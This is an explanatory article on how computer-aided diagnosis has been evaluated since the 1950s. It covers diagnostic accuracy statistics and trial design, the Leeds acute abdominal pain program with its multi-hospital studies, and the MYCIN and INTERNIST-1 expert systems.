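# Computer-Aided Diagnosis Since the 1970s and How to Judge Whether AI Assistants Help

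## What it means for a diagnostic aid to work

Computer-aided diagnosis is the use of software to help a person work out what is wrong with a patient. The person may be a surgeon in an emergency department, a radiologist reading breast X-rays, a clinician in a primary care clinic or somebody at home with a headache. Most of this software is *diagnostic decision support*, which uses facts about a patient to suggest, rank or check diagnoses but leaves the decision to the person. The newest kind is the *language model assistant*, a program built on a large language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that answers questions or comments on a person's work in ordinary text. Researchers have built and tested diagnostic aids for more than half a century, but they have often counted only how many cases the software gets right, which is easy to measure but shows little about whether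 patients end up better off.

### What a diagnosis is for

A diagnosis explains a health problem so that somebody can act on it. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by a US expert committee, defines a diagnostic error as a failure to establish an accurate and timely explanation of the problem or to communicate that explanation to the patient. Under this definition, even a correct diagnosis is an error if it comes too late or the patient never hears it. Diagnostic errors cause harm mostly through treatment, because a patient with the wrong diagnosis may get a drug or an operation she does not need, or go without one that could save her life.

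The correct diagnosis is often uncertain. Thousands of diseases share a limited number of symptoms, so many look alike at first. Diseases also develop over time, and some patients never show the textbook signs. An older person having a heart attack may be tired and confused but have no chest pain. *Patient and clinician experiences of uncertainty in the diagnostic process*, a literature review, finds uncertainty at every step, from when a patient first contacts the health system to when a clinician tells them the diagnosis.

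Scoring a diagnostic aid requires a reference standard, an accepted way of deciding what the patient really had. The National Academies note that expert reviewers who read a patient's whole chart often disagree about whether anybody made an error. Recovery after treatment does not prove that the diagnosis was right either. Some conditions do have a good reference standard. Another National Academies volume gives the example of the stress electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity during exercise, which researchers have checked against X-ray images of the heart's arteries. Where the best available standard is a panel of doctors, a score of 90% means that the aid agreed with the panel 90% of the time.

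Clinicians do not need certainty before they act. AHRQ's *Embracing Uncertainty*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a patient with a cough, fever, shortness of breath and an unclear chest X-ray. Pneumonia is far from certain, yet antibiotics are probably the right choice. What counts is whether the probability of disease is high enough to justify treatment. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, whose work the National Academies draw on here, put the idea into a formula in the 1970s. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, H the harm of treating one who does not, and p the probability of disease. Treatment is worthwhile on average when

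p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H / (H + B).

If the benefit of treatment is nine times the harm, the threshold for treating is a 10% probability of disease. Advice that raises a doctor's estimate from 5% to 15% then changes the treatment, but advice that raises it from 40% to 70% does not, however good the advice is.

### The proposal to use computers

The idea that a computer could help with this kind of weighing dates from the 1950s. Ledley and Lusted (1959), in *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, a paper in the journal *Science*, described the reasoning of doctors in terms of symbolic logic, probability and value theory. Logic eliminates the diseases that contradict the findings. Probability ranks the ones that remain, and value theory, the mathematics of choosing between uncertain results, helps to pick a treatment. For the ranking they turned to Bayes' theorem:

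P(disease given findings) = P(findings given disease) × P(disease) / P(findings)

The chance that a patient has a disease depends on how often the disease produces the patient's findings and on how common the disease is. A doctor can rarely calculate this in her head for a dozen diseases, but a computer can do it immediately if someone has collected the frequencies.

A few months later, Ledley and Lusted (1959), in *The Use of Electronic Computers to Aid in Medical Diagnosis*, listed the advantages they expected for physicians but cautioned that the methods still needed much testing "under practical conditions". The first large test of that kind came in the 1970s with the Leeds program for acute abdominal pain. The argument for some form of help has grown stronger since. The National Academies cite an estimate that a primary care clinician would have to read for 627.5 hours a month to keep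 up with the relevant literature.

### Three questions

Researchers can judge a diagnostic aid by its *standalone accuracy* (whether the system is right on its own), by *assisted performance* (whether people decide better with it than similar people do without it), and by *patient outcomes* (whether patients then fare better, for example in recovery, complications, hospital admission or death). Studies of assisted performance usually rely on *process measures*, which describe the care given, such as whether the diagnosis was correct or the prescription suitable. A *human-in-the-loop evaluation* is any test that measures the decisions or results of people using the system, rather than the system's own answers.

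Radiologists met the same problem earlier, since a scanner can produce excellent pictures that change nobody's treatment. *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) sorts the evidence into six levels. Level 1 is the technical quality of the images, and level 2 is the accuracy of the diagnoses readers draw from them. Level 3 is a change in the referring doctor's thinking, level 4 a change in the plan for the patient, and level 5 a change in the patient's outcome. Level 6 covers costs and benefits to society. On this account, success at each level is necessary for success at the levels above it but does not guarantee it.

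Standalone accuracy belongs at level 2, assisted performance mainly at levels 3 and 4, and patient outcomes at level 5. Standalone accuracy is a slightly awkward fit for level 2. A scan has no diagnostic accuracy until somebody interprets it, so an imaging study at that level usually includes a human reader. But a diagnostic program produces its own answer, which researchers can score without involving a doctor. They can therefore report impressive accuracy without having learned anything about the people who will use the program.

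There are many ways for the benefit to disappear between one level and the next. The doctor may have known the answer already, or may not believe the program. She may accept its diagnosis and give the treatment she was going to give anyway. Or the treatment changes and the patient does no better, because no good treatment exists. Evidence about these later steps is scarce even for ordinary medical tests: most research on them stops at accuracy, according to the National Academies, who also cite studies in which 20 to 50% of advanced imaging results did not provide information that improved the patient's outcome. (Those studies gave no credit for negative results that usefully influenced the doctor's decisions, so the share may be too high.)

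The claim that lower levels are *necessary* is less certain for software than for scanners. A doctor who has to type thirty findings into a program must first collect them, and this more careful examination could help the patient even if the program's answer were worthless.

In 2009, Charles Friedman proposed a "fundamental theorem" for his field, biomedical informatics (the study of information and computing in medicine and biology). It states that a person working with an information resource is better than the same person unassisted. The comparison does not include the machine working alone, so a program less accurate than its user could pass Friedman's test if it caught mistakes the user missed. Even a much more accurate program could fail if the user ignored or misunderstood its output.

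Maojo and Kulikowski (2013), in *Note on Friedman's 'what informatics is and isn't'*, objected that this is an intuitive hypothesis rather than a theorem, and too general for anyone to deduce, demonstrate or falsify. They added that computers can make work worse when an organisation introduces them badly. Their criticism of the general statement seems right. But once someone specifies the tool, the users and the task, the statement becomes a prediction that an experiment can refute, and it is most useful in that form.

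Payne, Chen and Longhurst (2026), in *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era*, propose that a health system that keeps learning and keeps improving the collaboration between people and AI will outperform humans or AI alone. This sets a higher standard than the original theorem, because the combination must outperform the AI as well as the person. The article is a viewpoint with no data of its own, so it leaves open whether any particular pairing of person and AI meets that standard.

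### Sensitivity, specificity and false alarms

No single number describes a system's standalone accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. If 10 patients in 1,000 have a disease, a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 9 patients with the disease and 99 without it, giving a positive predictive value of about 8%.

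| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| No alarm | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The system catches nine of the ten sick patients but also raises 99 false alarms, so its positive predictive value is 9 out of 108, or about 8%. This value is low because the disease is rare. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had it, the same system would raise 180 correct alarms and 80 false ones, and its positive predictive value would be 69%. The percentage of correct answers is also a poor guide, because the system in the table scores 90% and a program that never raised an alarm would score 99%.

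Bayes' theorem gives the 8% more directly. Before the alarm, the odds of disease are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. An alarm multiplies them by the sensitivity divided by one minus the specificity, here 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, which makes 1 to 11, or about 8%. The same happens with real tests. AHRQ gives the example of an 80-year-old man with high blood pressure and swollen legs who worries about heart failure. His chance of having it is about 2%, and an abnormal result on the usual blood test would raise it only to about 8%. Doctors can overlook how low the chance was before the test. The National Academies mention studies in which doctors mistook a false positive HIV screening test in a low-risk patient for an infection.

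Many systems compute a risk score and raise an alarm when it passes a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more sick patients but raises more false alarms, so a sensitivity figure means little without the matching specificity. Researchers often summarise performance across all cut-offs with the *area under the curve*, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. This measure does not account for how common the disease is, so it does not indicate how many false alarms staff will face.

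All of these figures depend on the place and time as well as the program. *Dataset shift* is a change in patients, recording or practice that makes a system less accurate than it was where its developers built it. For example, a hospital may treat older patients than those in the original data, or order a blood test earlier in the illness. Payne and colleagues call for continuous monitoring after a system enters use, because its performance can drift.

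Users can also show *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong or to miss what it fails to flag. The one sick patient in the table who set off no alarm might have done better with a doctor who had no system and therefore looked harder. Conversely, after enough false alarms, people may stop responding to the true ones.

For this reason, nobody can calculate assisted performance from the separate scores of doctor and machine. Suppose the doctor alone is right in 80% of cases and the machine in 90%, and they are never wrong on the same case. Then both are right in 70% of cases. A doctor who always sided with the correct answer when the two disagreed would be right in 100% of cases, and one who always sided with the wrong answer would be right in 70%, which is lower than either alone.

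### Comparing people with and without the tool

Researchers have to observe real users to find where in that range they fall. Many studies use *vignettes*, written patient cases with the relevant facts already selected. Every participant gets the same case, the researchers have settled on an answer in advance, and no patient is at risk. But much of diagnosis is obtaining the facts, perhaps in a short appointment with someone whose memory is poor, and vignettes leave that out.

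The *comparator* is what the unassisted group has instead of the tool, such as usual care, a paper form or a search engine. It determines what a difference between the groups means. If doctors with a program and a structured form do better than doctors with neither, the improvement may come from the form, and researchers need a group with only the form to find out. For a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms, a search engine is often the fairest comparator, since many people would otherwise use one. Friedman's "same person" is harder to arrange, because a doctor's first diagnosis of a patient influences the second. Researchers either have each doctor work through some cases with the tool and others without it, or compare separate groups of similar people.

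A *before-and-after study* compares results from before a tool was introduced with results from after. It is cheap and takes place in real care, but other things also change between the two periods. New staff arrive, the seasons change, and doctors take more care when they know they are being watched. A *randomised trial* addresses this problem by assigning patients or users to the tool or the comparator by chance, so that the groups differ at the start only by luck.

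If a trial randomises individual patients, a clinician who treats patients in both groups may apply what she learns from the tool to those treated without it. A *cluster-randomised trial* avoids this by randomising whole clusters, such as all the patients of one clinician. However, patients of the same clinician tend to resemble one another in their care and results, so each additional one adds less information. The standard correction divides the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number per clinician and r measures the resemblance. With 50 patients per clinician and r = 0.05, a trial of 1,000 patients provides about as much information as one that randomised 290 patients individually.

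Sample size matters most when a trial measures patient outcomes, because serious harm is uncommon in most settings. Under the usual conventions (an 80% chance of finding a real effect and a 5% risk of a false one), a trial that randomises individuals needs roughly 1,250 patients in each group to detect an improvement in correct diagnoses from 70% to 75%. It needs nearly 11,000 in each group to detect a fall in serious complications from 2% to 1.5%. Many trials therefore use process measures instead, and a trial that finds no difference in deaths may have been too small to detect one.

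## The Leeds program for acute abdominal pain

In the early 1970s, a group at the University of Leeds led by the surgeon Tim de Dombal put Ledley and Lusted's proposal into practice. Their program, AAPHelp, estimated the cause of acute abdominal pain, defined as pain that began within the past week. Hospitals used versions of it for two decades.

If a surgeon delays operating on a patient with acute abdominal pain, an inflamed appendix may perforate (burst), which makes death several times more likely, but operating at once may mean unnecessary surgery. In *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, a review for the British National Health Service, Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006) describe rates of 25% for unnecessary operations and 20% for perforations. About half of the patients who reach hospital with acute abdominal pain have *non-specific abdominal pain*,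 for which doctors never identify a serious cause.

De Dombal's group deliberately chose acute abdominal pain, Hasman notes in a commentary on their work. The condition is common, and a handful of diseases account for nearly all cases. Doctors diagnose it mostly from what the patient tells them and what they can feel during an examination. An operation often reveals the cause, so the reference standard is better than in much of medicine.

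### How the program worked

The clinician examined the patient and recorded the findings on a structured paper form with about 36 items, such as where the pain started and whether it had moved. Somebody then entered the answers into the computer, which listed possible diagnoses with a probability for each. The first installation ran on a 4.7-tonne machine and could take 20 minutes per patient, according to *Déjà vu in healthcare AI* (Wong, Evans and colleagues, 2026), an editorial on the program's history.

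The probabilities came from counting. The group collected records of past patients and worked out how often each finding occurred with each disease. Bayes' theorem can turn such frequencies into the probability of each disease, but a patient has many findings at once. Even if each of the 36 items had only two possible answers, there would be nearly 69 billion combinations, far too many for anyone to count. The program therefore treated the findings as independent of one another within each disease, which let it multiply their separate frequencies:

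P(disease given findings) ∝ P(disease) × P(finding 1 given disease) × P(finding 2 given disease) × …

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The program calculates the right-hand side for every disease on its list, then scales the results so they add up to 100%. Statisticians call this method *naive Bayes* because of the independence assumption.

Here is an example with two diagnoses and invented numbers. Suppose that 30% of past patients had appendicitis and 70% had non-specific pain, and that three findings occurred this often:

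| Finding | Appendicitis | Non-specific pain |
|---|---|---|
| Pain has moved to the lower right | 60% | 15% |
| Loss of appetite | 80% | 40% |
| Abdominal muscles tense when pressed | 50% | 20% |

Suppose a new patient has all three findings. The score for appendicitis is 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.072, and the score for non-specific pain is 0.70 × 0.15 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.0084. The probability of appendicitis is 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.0084), or about 90%. If the pain had not moved, the program would use 40% and 85% in the first row instead, and the probability would be about 50%.

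Real findings are not independent. Suppose the form also asks about nausea, and that in both diseases the patients with nausea are exactly the ones who have lost their appetite. The extra question adds no information, but the program multiplies by 0.80 and 0.40 a second time, and the probability of appendicitis rises from 90% to 94%. Many overlapping questions can push the probabilities close to 0 or 100%. *Effective Confidence Region Prediction Using Probability Forecasters* (2024) gives examples from abdominal pain records collected in Edinburgh, where naive Bayes produced much more extreme probabilities than another method. For one patient who had dyspepsia (indigestion), naive Bayes diagnosed intestinal obstruction and ranked dyspepsia sixth, at about 2%.

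The program can still rank the right disease first when its probabilities are too extreme, so these errors do little harm if a doctor uses only the top-ranked diagnosis. But a doctor deciding whether appendicitis is likely enough to justify surgery needs an accurate probability.

### The first comparisons in Leeds

During 1971, de Dombal's group followed 304 patients in one surgical unit at Leeds General Infirmary. They gave the computer the findings of the registrar (a surgeon in the middle of training) and later checked its first choice against the final diagnosis. The computer was right in 91.8% of cases. The most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 79.6%, registrars in 77.0% and house surgeons, the most junior doctors, in 72.2%.

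The researchers withheld the computer's output from the clinicians to avoid influencing treatment. The famous 91.8% figure, which the group published in 1972, therefore measures the program's accuracy on its own, not how well clinicians performed with its help.

The study was a fairly strict test of the program's standalone accuracy. The researchers counted as failures ten cases that the program could not have got right. Eight patients had conditions outside its list, and the clinicians could not agree on the findings for the other two. The senior clinician also often saw the patient some hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The program correctly diagnosed 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, while the surgeons first diagnosed six of the 85 as non-specific pain and operated on those patients only after more than eight hours. The program misdiagnosed non-specific pain as appendicitis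 in 6 patients, compared with 27 for the senior clinicians.

In 1974 de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported similar scores in a series of 552 patients, 91.5% for the computer and 81.2% for the senior clinician. But the clinicians had improved markedly during the trial. The share of appendices that perforated before the operation fell from 36% to 4%, and unnecessary operations also fell sharply. After the trial closed in August 1972, both rose back towards their old levels.

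Wilson and colleagues then tested a smaller desk-top version in a study published in 1975. Liu and colleagues class the study as a switchback design, in which researchers introduce a tool and later withdraw it. The doctors again did better during the study and slipped back afterwards, so the improvement did not come from a lasting gain in knowledge. De Dombal and colleagues suggested that clinicians had benefited from constant feedback and from the discipline of communicating with a computer. A registrar who must record whether the pain has moved has to ask the patient, and one who knows that somebody will check his diagnosis may think about it for longer. These effects don't depend on the computer's answer and would end with the trial.

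### Eight hospitals and 16,737 patients

The largest British test of the program took place in the 1980s. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported on 16,737 patients at eight hospitals. This time the doctors could see the program's answers. By then it ran on small machines such as the Apple IIe and compared each patient with data on 6,000 others from 13 countries.

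The researchers mainly compared 4,075 patients from a baseline period before the computers arrived with 12,662 from the test period that followed.

| Measure | Before | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Team's diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Inflamed appendices that had perforated | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Operations that found nothing needing emergency surgery | 313 a year | 174 a year |
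| Errors that delayed surgery by a day or otherwise endangered life | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

At the three hospitals that admitted patients through an emergency department equipped with a computer, the admission rate also fell from 55.8% to 47.4%. The researchers estimated that the whole project saved 8,516 nights in hospital.

Perforation is a patient outcome, and its rate fell substantially. The fall in the death rate, from 1.20% to 0.92%, is much less certain. These percentages correspond to about 49 deaths before and 116 after, and the p-value was 0.34, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in three. Researchers would need about 21,000 patients in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of this size, so even this study was too small to settle whether the system saved lives.

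The two periods had similar patients arriving at a similar rate, but the hospitals had introduced forms, project assistants and regular scrutiny along with the machine, and any of these could have caused the improvement. The way the researchers scored diagnoses also matters. They counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and the share of cases in which the first doctor recorded none fell from 14% to 2%. If doctors who had previously left the space blank were right as often as their colleagues once they had to commit themselves, this change alone would explain about 8 of the 20 percentage points gained. (Definite but wrong diagnoses became less common as well, so it is not the whole explanation.)

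### Separating the form, the feedback and the computer

In four of the eight hospitals, Adams and colleagues tried to find out which part of the package worked. They divided 112 doctors into four groups. One group had only the structured form, one had the form and the computer, one had the form and feedback on its performance, and one had all three. This *factorial design*, which varies two or more components separately, would also suit tests of today's assistants.

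The original paper does not support Wong and colleagues' description of the study as one of the first randomised trials of computerised decision support. Adams and colleagues write only that the doctors "were divided into four groups", without explaining how, and their statistical footnote gives reasons for not randomising patients. Liu and colleagues classed the work as a cohort study and excluded it from their review of randomised trials. They also objected to pooling the results, because the hospitals had followed different protocols and had in effect run eight separate studies.

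The accuracy of the first diagnosis rose from 45.7% in the earlier period to 56.7% among doctors who had only the form. It reached 64.8% among doctors who had the form and were encouraged to use the computer, and with feedback as well, every hospital averaged at least 68%. The form therefore appears to have added 11 percentage points and the computer another 8. The estimate for the computer is more reliable because it compares doctors within the test period, though the groups may have differed from the start. Every group in that period had the form, so its effect could only be estimated by comparison with the earlier period.

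Wong and colleagues conclude that disciplined data collection and other changes in the clinical process improved accuracy more than the computer's advice did. They also note that the form with feedback performed nearly as well as the full system. In the 1986 paper's statistical analysis, however, the form and the computer made significant contributions of about equal size.

In 1992 Wellwood and colleagues published results from 40 doctors at Whipps Cross Hospital in London, one of the eight hospitals. Liu and colleagues re-analysed these results as a cluster-randomised trial. They found no other randomised evidence on how such a tool affects patients. The last column of the table below gives the share of appendicitis cases that the doctor's first diagnosis identified.

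| Group | Patients | Admitted to hospital | Appendicitis identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 1,610 | 42.8% | 28.4% |
| Form | 1,598 | 38.2% | 42.4% |
| Form and computer | 986 | 38.5% | 47.9% |
| Form, computer and feedback | 999 | 34.2% | 45.6% |

The group with no tool was probably not randomised. It has 1,610 patients and 689 admissions, while Adams and colleagues report 1,611 patients and 689 admissions at Whipps Cross before the computer arrived. The other three groups total 3,583 patients and 1,332 admissions, exactly the 1986 figures for the hospital's test period. The no-tool patients therefore seem to come from the earlier period, and the 1992 paper seems to be a closer look at part of the 1986 data rather than a second, independent study.

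If so, only the last three rows compare doctors who worked over the same period. In these rows, admission rates were about the same without the computer (38.2%) and with it (38.5%). Doctors with the computer did better at identifying appendicitis, but each group had fewer than a hundred cases, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Admissions were about 4 percentage points lower with feedback, but that group had only eight doctors, so chance could explain this too. Liu and colleagues found no clear differences in perforations or unnecessary operations, both of which were rare.

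This was also a weak test of the computer, because the doctors often didn't use it. Those who had access used it in about half of the eligible cases, and in only 39% was the output available before they made their diagnosis. The result therefore shows the effect of offering the program to busy junior doctors, and the average could hide an effect in the cases where they read the advice in time.

Wellwood and colleagues traced most of the benefit to better recognition of non-specific abdominal pain, so the patients who gained most were those who had nothing seriously wrong and could go home. The 1986 figures for Whipps Cross are consistent with this. The admission rate fell from 28.8% to 18.9% among patients with non-specific pain and rose from about 72% to 78% among all other patients (calculated by subtraction).

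In *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care in patients with acute abdominal pain?*, De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam (1991) compared live computer advice with computer-based teaching, studying 12,506 patients at Whipps Cross and at Airedale General Hospital in Yorkshire. Doctors with the form and live advice did better than doctors with only the form, but doctors with the form and a teaching package did at least as well as those with live advice. The researchers compared groups of doctors in different periods without randomising them, so small differences mean little. Still, the result is striking coming from the program's own inventor, because it implies that doctors could learn what the program offered and then work without it.

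Other evidence is mixed on whether the form or the computer was responsible for the improvement. When a hospital in West Lothian, Scotland, adopted the system in the 1970s, the accuracy of the first diagnosis rose from 55% to 77%, although the computer's output arrived far too late to influence many decisions. Most of that gain must have come from the form and the regular review of results. But in some hospitals that lost the computer and kept the forms, perforations and unnecessary operations returned towards their earlier levels. That is hard to explain if the form alone produced the improvement, though doctors may fill in a form more carefully when they know a computer will process it.

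By 1990 De Dombal, in *Computer-aided decision support in acute abdominal pain*, argued that decision support brought substantial benefits but that these were "mostly due to the constant stimulus" it gave to doctors. His sharpest critic, Graham Sutton, had already reached a similar view of the cause. In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Sutton (1989) reviewed the research and criticized its poor trial design, bias and selective reporting. But he accepted that patients had done better after the system was introduced, and credited much of the improvement to structured data collection and some to feedback. He wanted future work to concentrate on those two rather than on the computer.

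Sutton went a little too far. The 1986 and 1991 studies found that doctors with the form and the computer did better than doctors with the form alone. The best estimate is that the computer added 8 points of diagnostic accuracy, which is not trivial. But no randomised comparison confirms this gain, and there was no corresponding improvement in admissions at Whipps Cross. The teaching result also suggests that the useful part was the knowledge drawn from thousands of past patients, which doctors can learn without a computer calculating probabilities at the bedside.

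### Accuracy in other places and later years

The program became less accurate when it left the unit where its inventors had built it. Wong and colleagues recount a significant drop in an early test in Copenhagen, which is a case of dataset shift. The Leeds group responded by collecting data from more countries, and later international studies with more than 15,000 patients found much smaller differences between sites. Accuracy could also fall when the program moved to a different kind of department. In 1977 Wilson and colleagues reported on 1,196 patients in a city emergency department, where the doctors were right in 65.6% of cases and the program in 65%. The program's data came from surgical patients, but the department saw a broader mix of complaints.

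In the eight-hospital study, the program's first choice was right in 68.2% of the cases that doctors ran through it, well below its 91.8% in 1972. Doctors had left out some patients whose diagnosis they thought was obvious, but including them raised the figure only slightly, to just over 70%.

Liu and colleagues looked for the same pattern across 30 studies of decision tools for abdominal pain, including the Leeds program. They measured accuracy by the *diagnostic odds ratio*, the odds of a positive result in patients with the disease divided by the odds in patients without it. The ratio was about eight times higher when researchers tested a tool where it had been developed than when they tested it elsewhere, and three times higher when the developers ran the test than when independent researchers did. In the 1972 study, the developers tested the Leeds program where they had developed it,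 so it had both advantages.

The most damaging figures come from *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989), which tested the program on 6,962 cases from three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48 to 59% of cases, depending on the hospital, and an amended version was right in 56 to 62%. The clinicians were right in 65% at all three hospitals. Sutton concluded that systems using Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

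The comparison was somewhat unfair to the original program, which did not cover gynaecological or urological causes of pain. The conclusion also goes beyond the evidence, because a program's scores when tested alone do not show whether it helps its users. Sutton's figures do rule out the 1972 hope that the computer would routinely outperform the surgeon.

Accuracy could also decline within a single hospital. Wong and colleagues describe a Scottish centre that followed the program for 15 years. The program did better than all the clinicians at first, but its accuracy fell from 78% to 55%, below the junior doctors' average, which stayed the same. Wong and colleagues call this one of the first known examples of data drift, or dataset shift over time.

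Another explanation in the editorial comes from Susan Clamp, who co-wrote it and had worked on the original program. She recalls that doctors gradually stopped using the program for obvious cases. The remaining cases were harder, so its accuracy would have fallen even if nothing else had changed. This could explain the whole decline only if doctors left out a great many patients. If the program was right in 95% of obvious cases and 55% of the rest, for example, obvious cases would have had to make up more than half of the original total, and doctors would have had to stop entering all of them. Both causes probably contributed, but nobody can say in what proportion because Clamp's observation is unpublished.

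### Use after the trials

Keeping doctors interested was harder than getting them started. In the eight-hospital study, doctors obtained computer feedback in about 74% of the cases where the researchers encouraged it, but in 30% of the cases a research assistant operated the computer for them. Of the 76 users who answered a survey, nearly a third said the system took too long when they were busy, though 94% thought it should be more widely available. In Winchester, one of the eight hospitals, doctors at first used the computer for 64% of patients, but this fell to 10% as their interest faded.

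Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, studied seven health districts in north-west England that introduced the system on trial in 1987. After 12 months only two still used it in routine care. The chief executives, consultants and clerical staff they interviewed described three main obstacles: senior doctors did not support the system, junior doctors disliked it, and there were too few clerks to help run it. The published results had been good, but buying the computer did not automatically give a district the project assistants and committed surgeons that the hospitals in the published trials had.

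A paper form is much easier to keep in use. Liu and colleagues calculated that a paper checklist would probably be 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than a computer-based tool. The estimate depends heavily on their assumptions, and they called for studies that compare the two directly.

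## Expert systems for general diagnosis, from MYCIN to DXplain

The Leeds program covered a few causes of one complaint, and its numbers came from thousands of patient records. For most diseases, nobody had collected such records. So during the 1970s, American researchers built *expert systems*, programs that store specialists' knowledge in a form a computer can reason with. Stanford University researchers designed MYCIN to choose antibiotics for serious infections, and a University of Pittsburgh group designed INTERNIST-1 for all of internal medicine. Later programs such as QMR, Iliad and DXplain made similar knowledge available to ordinary doctors.

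### MYCIN and the meningitis cases

MYCIN's knowledge consisted mainly of if-then rules. One rule stated that if an organism is Gram-negative (it fails to hold a particular dye), rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen, there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it is *Bacteroides*. *Details of the Consultation System* calls this number a certainty factor. It runs from −1 to +1, with negative values for evidence against a conclusion. When two rules supported the same conclusion, the second factor set the fraction of the remaining gap to 1 that was added to the first. Factors of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, gave 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. Specialists supplied the factors from judgment, so the system did not require statistics from patient records.

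The program used *backward chaining*, which means it worked backwards from possible conclusions. To decide whether the organism was *Bacteroides*, it found the rules with that conclusion and checked their conditions one by one. If other rules could not establish a condition, it prompted the physician with a question. Physicians could also ask for the reasoning behind a question or a conclusion. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the builders' retrospective, gives the number of organisms on the program's list as 120.

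In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested the program on meningitis, an infection around the brain that doctors often have to treat before the laboratory has identified the organism. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a more junior specialist, a resident and a medical student recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that some came from a computer program.

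| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases where a majority of raters (five or more of the eight) accepted the treatment | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Treatment the patients received | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Average of the five Stanford specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
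| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, on ten cases, so the study shows that it was about as good as the specialists but cannot establish that it was better. Everyone scored low because the raters disagreed with each other. In one case, MYCIN prescribed penicillin for meningococcal meningitis. Four of the raters would have done the same, but the other four marked the prescription as unacceptable because they would have added a second drug.

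The patients' own doctors never missed a treatable organism either, but they prescribed more drugs. They gave two or three antibiotics in eight cases, and in six of those one antibiotic or none would have been enough. MYCIN might therefore have spared patients some unnecessary drugs, but the study didn't test this because it measured only standalone accuracy.

By the time the results appeared, the Stanford group had stopped developing the program. They had planned to test it on hospital wards but never did. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter by the builders, explains that the group expected doctors to reject it for "mundane reasons quite separate from its excellent decision-making performance". Most physicians were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics and saw no need for advice. A doctor who did want it would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer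 a long series of questions, many about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. The doctor also could not volunteer a crucial finding and had to wait for the program to ask about it.

Some of the reasons had nothing to do with doctors. Two of the project's infectious disease experts were leaving Stanford, money for expanding the knowledge base was hard to find, and the computer scientists had become more interested in new designs. After work stopped in 1978, the advice became outdated within five years, as new antibiotics changed the treatment of several common infections.

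The group applied these lessons to ONCOCIN, a program for planning chemotherapy that entered limited use in a Stanford clinic in May 1981. Doctors spent 5 to 7 minutes at the terminal filling in a screen that looked like their usual paper form and replaced it, so the program did not add to their work. They could enter facts in any order and change the recommended treatment. In a survey by the same group, physicians rated an advice program's ability to explain its reasoning as the most important requirement. MYCIN could explain its reasoning, but this would not have shortened a one-hour consultation.

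### How INTERNIST-1 scored diseases

The Pittsburgh group took on a much larger problem, diagnosis across general internal medicine. Jack Myers, a physician whom other doctors consulted about their hardest cases, and Harry Pople, a computer scientist, led the group, and Randolph Miller joined them as a medical student. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a knowledge base of more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings that took 15 person-years to build.

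Each disease had a profile that listed its findings, each with two numbers. The *evoking strength*, from 0 to 5, rated how strongly the finding suggested the disease, and the *frequency*, from 1 to 5, rated how often patients with the disease had the finding. These two numbers are rough versions of positive predictive value and sensitivity. Every finding also had an *import* from 1 to 5, which rated how important it was to explain the finding in any patient. A mild symptom common in healthy people would get a 1, and a finding that a doctor must never ignore would get a 5.

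The program converted these ratings into points and added them up for every disease that could explain at least one of the patient's findings.

| Rating | Finding present and explained by the disease (evoking strength) | Finding expected but absent (frequency) | Finding present but unexplained (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
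| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

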